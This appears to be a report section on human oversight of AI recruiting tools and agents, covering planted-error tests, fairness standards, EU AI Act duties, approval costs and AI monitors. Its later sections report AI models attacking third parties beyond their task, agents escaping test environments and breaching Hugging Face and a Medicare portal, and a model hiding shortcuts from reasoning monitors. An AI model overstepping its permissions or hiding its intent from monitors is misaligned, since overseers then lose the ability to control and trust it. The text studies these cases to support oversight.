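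Some employers may want to plant many errors on purpose to keep recruiters alert, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments in which volunteers looked for rare shapes on a screen. Either two people checked each image, or one person did, with enough known targets added that 44% of the images contained one instead of 4%. In the second experiment, whose shapes looked more like tumours, adding targets produced more hits and more false alarms, with no convincing evidence of better sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from other shapes). The paper cites two earlier studies, of baggage screeners and of cervical cancer screening, in which short bursts of frequent targets did improve sensitivity. For the hiring tool, making recruiters readier to flag errors might be welcome if missed errors do serious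 harm. Otherwise, it could worsen an already bad ratio of false alarms to errors caught.

### Fairness to applicants and staff

A planted error must not deprive a real person of an interview, as could happen if the employer lowered a real nurse's score as a test and the recruiter missed it. The employer can avoid this by using invented applicants, provided that the system removes them before anyone fills the interview places. The EDPS checklist recommends planted anomalies only where they neither affect individuals nor make the overseers perform worse.

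Recruiters should know that tests take place, but not when. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the added targets because they thought nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. Secret tests could also make recruiters suspicious of every odd CV, which would raise F.

Employers also have to decide what a poor result means for the recruiter. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Applying that rule to recruiters would often be unfair if each saw only a few planted errors. If ten recruiters share the 50 errors, each sees five, and a recruiter who normally catches 60% would catch two or fewer about a third of the time by chance. The pooled result gives some evidence about the screen, the training and the workload, but very little about any one recruiter.

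In *Human review*, the ICO asks organisations to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

### Testing again after an update

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test, for instance after updates or staff changes. The benefit condition gives a reason to repeat it whenever the tool's error rate changes, even if the update improves the tool. Suppose a more selective recruiter catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes only 2% of correct scores. When the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 scores, she misses 20 and adds 19, so her review reduces the total from 50 to 39. If the firm then improves the tool so that it makes only 10 errors in 1,000, she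 misses 4 and adds about 20, so her review raises the total from 10 to 24.

She is as good at her job as before, with a ratio of 30, but the required ratio has risen from 19 to 99. If missing an error is ten times as bad as spoiling a correct score, her checking still does more good than harm. Otherwise, the employer might ask her to review fewer cases while still letting her override any score.

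An update can also change H and F, as can a new screen, a heavier workload or a new team. Between such changes, planting a few errors each week would give the employer an early sign of trouble.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Everything so far depends on knowing which scores are wrong. People can usually agree that the tool has misread a date, but they may disagree about whether a score is unfair. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all be met at once.

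Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and the tool selects exactly those 100 people for interviews. This is fair by one standard because every qualified applicant gets an interview, but unfair by another because the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, well below four-fifths. If an overseer steps in to raise the number of women, her action is a false override by the first standard and a hit by the second. No test can measure her sensitivity until someone has chosen between the two standards. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat this choice as a necessary part of applying signal detection to unfairness.

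The employer should make the choice before the test, write down the reasons, and involve people who represent applicants. Discrimination law limits what it may choose. The employer could also report H and F under both standards. If an overseer does well under one and badly under the other, readers can see that the disagreement is about values rather than her attention.

Some kinds of unfairness are easier to test for than others. Most people would accept that two identical CVs should not get different scores because of the applicant's first name. An employer that plants a gap of this kind should use it to test the technician who compares groups, rather than the recruiter. For example, the employer could lower the women's scores by three points in a copy of last month's data and see whether the technician reports the difference.

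For judgements of quality, a panel can supply the missing answer. Three senior nurses might separately decide which of 100 applicants deserve an interview. If they all agree on 70, the employer can use those 70 to calculate H and F. On the other 30, neither decision by the recruiter should count as an error, but the employer can still check whether she treats similar cases alike and gives job-related reasons. The 70 are likely to be the easier cases, so the result will probably overstate how well she does. The nurses may also share a prejudice, for instance against foreign qualifications, and a recruiter who shares it would get an excellent score.

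## What changes when the system is an agent that acts on its own?

The recruiter could test a ranking tool's scores against the CVs because nothing happened to an applicant until somebody acted on the ranking or a scheduled email went out. Suppose the software firm turns the tool into an agent that reads the CVs, ranks the applicants, books the interviews and sends the rejections itself. Overseeing it then means monitoring much more in less time.

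*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that performs a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks, uses outside tools such as databases and email, and does not ask for approval at each step. Its actions change things outside the system, and it adjusts its plan to the results. If a nurse does not answer an interview invitation, for example, the agent might send a reminder or offer the place to someone else.

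### Long chains of small actions

Suppose the agent takes 12 actions for each applicant, such as opening the CV, extracting dates, calculating a score and checking a calendar. If each action is correct 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are correct is

0.99^12 ≈ 0.886

With 500 applicants, about 57 would have an error somewhere in their chain. Many of these errors would be harmless. But if the agent misreads a date in the second step, every later step builds on the mistake, and the resulting rejection email looks like any other.

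Actions that are harmless one at a time can also be harmful together, as in Janssen's example of the confidential documents and the trading desk. A recruiting agent could read health details in staff records and later put them in an email to managers. A recruiter who approves each action separately could easily miss the problem.

Speed makes both problems worse. At two seconds per action, the agent finishes all 6,000 actions in three hours and 20 minutes. A recruiter who starts checking after lunch may find that the agent has already sent most of the rejections.

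### What approving every action would cost

The obvious remedy is to make the agent wait for approval before each action. Assume that one of the 12 actions per applicant is an invitation or rejection, which takes five minutes to check against the CV, and that the other 11 take 30 seconds each:

Routine actions: 5,500 × 0.5 minutes ≈ 46 hours
Invitations and rejections: 500 × 5 minutes ≈ 42 hours

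The total is about 88 hours for one vacancy, or nearly 15 working days if the recruiter spends six hours a day on it. The times are guesses, but halving the time for routine actions would still leave about 65 hours. She would also be approving thousands of correct actions in a row, which would make her likely to stop noticing the wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Recruiter's time per vacancy | What it can miss |
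|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | About 88 hours | Errors she overlooks from tiredness or habit, and harmful combinations |
| Check a random 5% of actions | About 4 hours | Most individual errors, and the ones she finds may already have taken effect |
| Approve only invitations and rejections | About 42 hours | Harmful routine actions, such as opening the wrong records |
| Limit the agent's permissions | A few hours to set up, and more after each change | Wrong actions that the agent has permission to take |

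If reviewers approve only consequential actions, they save limited work here, because every applicant receives a consequential email. They would save far more with an agent whose actions are consequential only one time in 100, such as a purchasing agent that compares many offers and pays once.

Sampling takes little work but protects few individuals. If the agent wrongly rejects 20 applicants, a 5% sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^20). That might reveal a fault in time for the next vacancy, but the other 19 or so applicants would stay rejected.

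Limits on permissions require no human attention while the agent runs. The employer could let it draft rejections but not send them, and read applications but not staff health records. These limits don't prevent bad scores, because scoring is part of the agent's task. A sensible arrangement for hiring would combine narrow permissions, human approval of each invitation and rejection, and review of a 5% sample of the routine actions. This takes about 44 hours, half the time needed to approve everything.

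Telling an agent not to do something is a weaker safeguard than withholding the permission it would need, though instructions can help. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in simulations whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its authorised task and attack third parties. The model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The share fell substantially when the researchers stated that anything not listed was out of bounds.

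### When an agent is high-risk, and who its provider is

The AI Act does not mention agents as a category. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, so its risk level depends on how it is used. They list agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejections as high-risk.

A general office agent is harder to classify, because nobody built it specifically for hiring. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, whether it is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it across the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation. If the provider describes the agent as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, and the agent is high-risk. If the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications, one line in the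 terms of service forbidding its use for hiring is not enough to exclude that use.

An agent built on a general-purpose model also involves two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the system. Who owes the duties for the system depends on the case:

- **The software firm builds a recruiting agent on another company's model and sells it under its own name.** The firm is the provider of the agent. The other company answers only for the model.
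- **The model's developer sells a general office agent and promotes it for hiring, among other tasks.** The developer is the provider of a high-risk system, and the AI Office supervises it.
- **The developer clearly excludes hiring, but an employer sets up the agent to rank applicants.** The employer has probably changed the intended purpose, which makes it the provider under Article 25.

Under Article 25, an employer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk agent already on the market or by substantially modifying such an agent. In the first case, a contract may allocate the duties differently.

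The employer that repurposes an office agent is in the worst position. As a provider, it would need technical documentation, test results and a conformity assessment for an agent whose underlying model it may be unable to inspect. It is also unclear how little use is enough to make an employer a provider. If one recruiter pastes 20 CVs into the office agent and asks for a ranking, the employer may have changed the agent's purpose, or the recruiter may only have misused it, since the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until it publishes them, an employer would be wise to prohibit such use unless it is ready to take on a provider's duties.

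### Autonomy and the safe stop

Article 14 requires oversight measures that match, among other things, a system's "level of autonomy". For many agents, this level is adjustable. The same recruiting agent might need approval for every email, only for rejections, or for none. The firm should therefore specify the oversight each setting needs, because one set of instructions for all three would be hard to defend.

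Overseers must also, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to stop the system in a safe state. A tool that only scores CVs can usually stop at any point. But suppose the recruiter stops the agent while it is moving interviews to another day. It has cancelled 40 appointments and rebooked 25, so 15 applicants now have no interview. A safe stop would block new actions, complete or reverse the half-finished ones, and give the recruiter a list of everything the agent did. She cannot take back a rejection that an applicant has read, but she can use the list to send a correction.

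The stop should also work without the agent's cooperation. A button that cuts off the agent's access to email and the calendar works even if the agent would have ignored a message telling it to stop. For cybersecurity, Nannini and colleagues similarly want providers to restrict an agent's privileges outside the language model.

### Can a high-risk agent comply at all?

In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that graduated oversight can satisfy Article 14. In this approach, software scores the risk of every action the agent attempts, then permits it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and records the reason. Banks handle payments similarly, scoring all of them and having staff examine a small fraction. The software should also report how uncertain each score is. Human review is more important for an action scored 0.4 if its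 risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if the range is 0.35 to 0.45.

Remy Wehrung objected in the same discussion that this starts too late, and that if an agent can read, export and delete data, the employer should first have to explain why it granted all three permissions together. Wehrung also warned that scoring software nobody can inspect only moves the opacity from the agent to the software supervising it. Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool of this kind, replied that nobody can check the reasons for granting permissions without a record of how the agent used them. By the end, the two largely agreed that an employer needs both the reasons and the record.

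The graduated approach fits the wording of Article 14, which requires proportionate measures but not approval of every output. Its weakness is that the scoring can rate a risky action as low-risk, so the employer also needs to check a sample of the low-risk actions, just as it would check a sample of the CVs that preselection software didn't pass on for review.

The opposing view is that some agents cannot lawfully do high-risk work. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

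1. A provider must show that its system complies, and must assess it again after a substantial modification.
2. An agent's behaviour can change during use, for instance as it accumulates memories or adapts to feedback.
3. Some of these changes are ones the provider planned for, and others could amount to a substantial modification.
4. A provider that cannot trace the changes cannot tell which kind has occurred, or whether its old test results still describe the agent.
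5. It therefore cannot show that the agent complies.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is convincing. If the recruiting agent has gradually learned to skip applicants who reply slowly, last year's bias test is no evidence of how it treats people with caring duties today. But the conclusion applies only to agents whose changes nobody can trace. The firm could keep the model version fixed, clear or record the agent's memory, restrict its tools and repeat the tests after each change. An agent restricted in this way might comply, but it would adapt less, and customers may be paying partly for its ability to adapt.

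The two views are therefore compatible. Graduated oversight works only if the records show what the agent did and how it has changed, and an agent without such records fails on either view. It is unclear how many commercial agents can produce them. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026, and one report they cite predicted that the technical standards would probably not fully cover the risks. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so there is still time to settle the matter.

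### Machines that watch agents

People cannot read everything an agent does, so companies use other AI models to monitor it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave the example of 10,000 lines of complex code, which no person could practically review. A monitor can read the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes before acting, or its internal activity. It flags cases for people to investigate, and researchers can measure its hits and false alarms just as they would a recruiter's.

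Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide some of these measurements in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. At Anthropic, they had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations for harmful requests. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

If a monitor performed equally well on the recruiting agent, and 20 of the 6,000 actions were wrong, it would catch about 16 of them, miss about four, and raise about 60 false alarms. The recruiter could check all the flagged actions in a little over six hours, instead of spending 88 hours approving every action. This is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues were looking for misuse by customers, not mistakes by an agent. They also measured agreement with another machine, which may have missed some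 cases.

AI systems that check each other can share blind spots. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by the closely related GPT-6 Astra. It failed to flag 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's published account does not give the number of records or explain the difference. The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications, as people sometimes do. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal, so an employer should test a monitor with and without the reasoning before relying on it.

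### When the written reasoning stops being a good record

Written reasoning is useful evidence because it often shows plainly what a model intends to do. OpenAI found in 2025 that punishing models in training for writing about taking shortcuts did not eliminate the misbehaviour and could make them hide their intent. It recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning.

Google reported a similar result in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions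 that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by what it said would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Google also did a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. According to the passages in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google still considers monitoring of written reasoning one of its most effective techniques, so it avoids training its models directly against its monitors.

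The record can also become less informative without any such penalty. OpenAI tested how well its models could change their written reasoning when instructed to, an ability it considers undesirable because it makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of medium length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 16.1%. But Astra did better on several broader safety tests and produced about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of internal coding tasks, so a model can behave better while becoming harder to check.

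Researchers are trying to read the model's internal activity instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models as a pair. The first turns the numbers inside a language model into a text description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about them. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods, which was necessary because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

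Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But its interpretability team stated on 3 December that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). An auditor should therefore treat a translated "thought" as a lead and check it against the agent's actions and records.

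### How late the evidence reaches outsiders

A monitor also produces no evidence while it is switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this monitoring was not running. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, later spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, so they could not test an explanation by running that model again.

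A breach in Australia the month before had stayed unknown to outsiders for much longer. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. It retrieved non-public files, though the government and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. The timeline comes mainly from government emails and messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

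| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |
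| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI told the government that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but four weeks is long when others might still be able to exploit the weakness, and OpenAI could have sent a short warning first. It also wrote to a mailbox for public tips, which TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* criticises as an amateurish choice for such an important company.

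The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The AI Act's 15-day reporting limit would not have shortened that delay, because the limit starts only at discovery. Only monitoring at the time could have led to earlier discovery. A similar reporting limit in Australia would have required a report by about 27 August, two weeks before the email.

The government had a chance to detect the breach itself, since the agent was acting on a government server. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the official investigation will also examine why government systems missed it. A server's records can show what an agent did there, but not its task or the reasoning it wrote. The government depended on OpenAI for that information.

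Other developers have had incidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a test environment was misconfigured. The company had made these incidents public on 30 July. The UK's AI Security Institute was running the test in which a fourth occurred, so it reported that incident itself, without having to wait for Anthropic to find it and decide whom to tell.

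An employer that uses an AI recruiting agent can put itself in a similar position. If it routes the agent's emails and calendar changes through its own systems and keeps the records there, it can see on the same day that the agent has rejected 200 people, even if the software firm hasn't noticed a problem.
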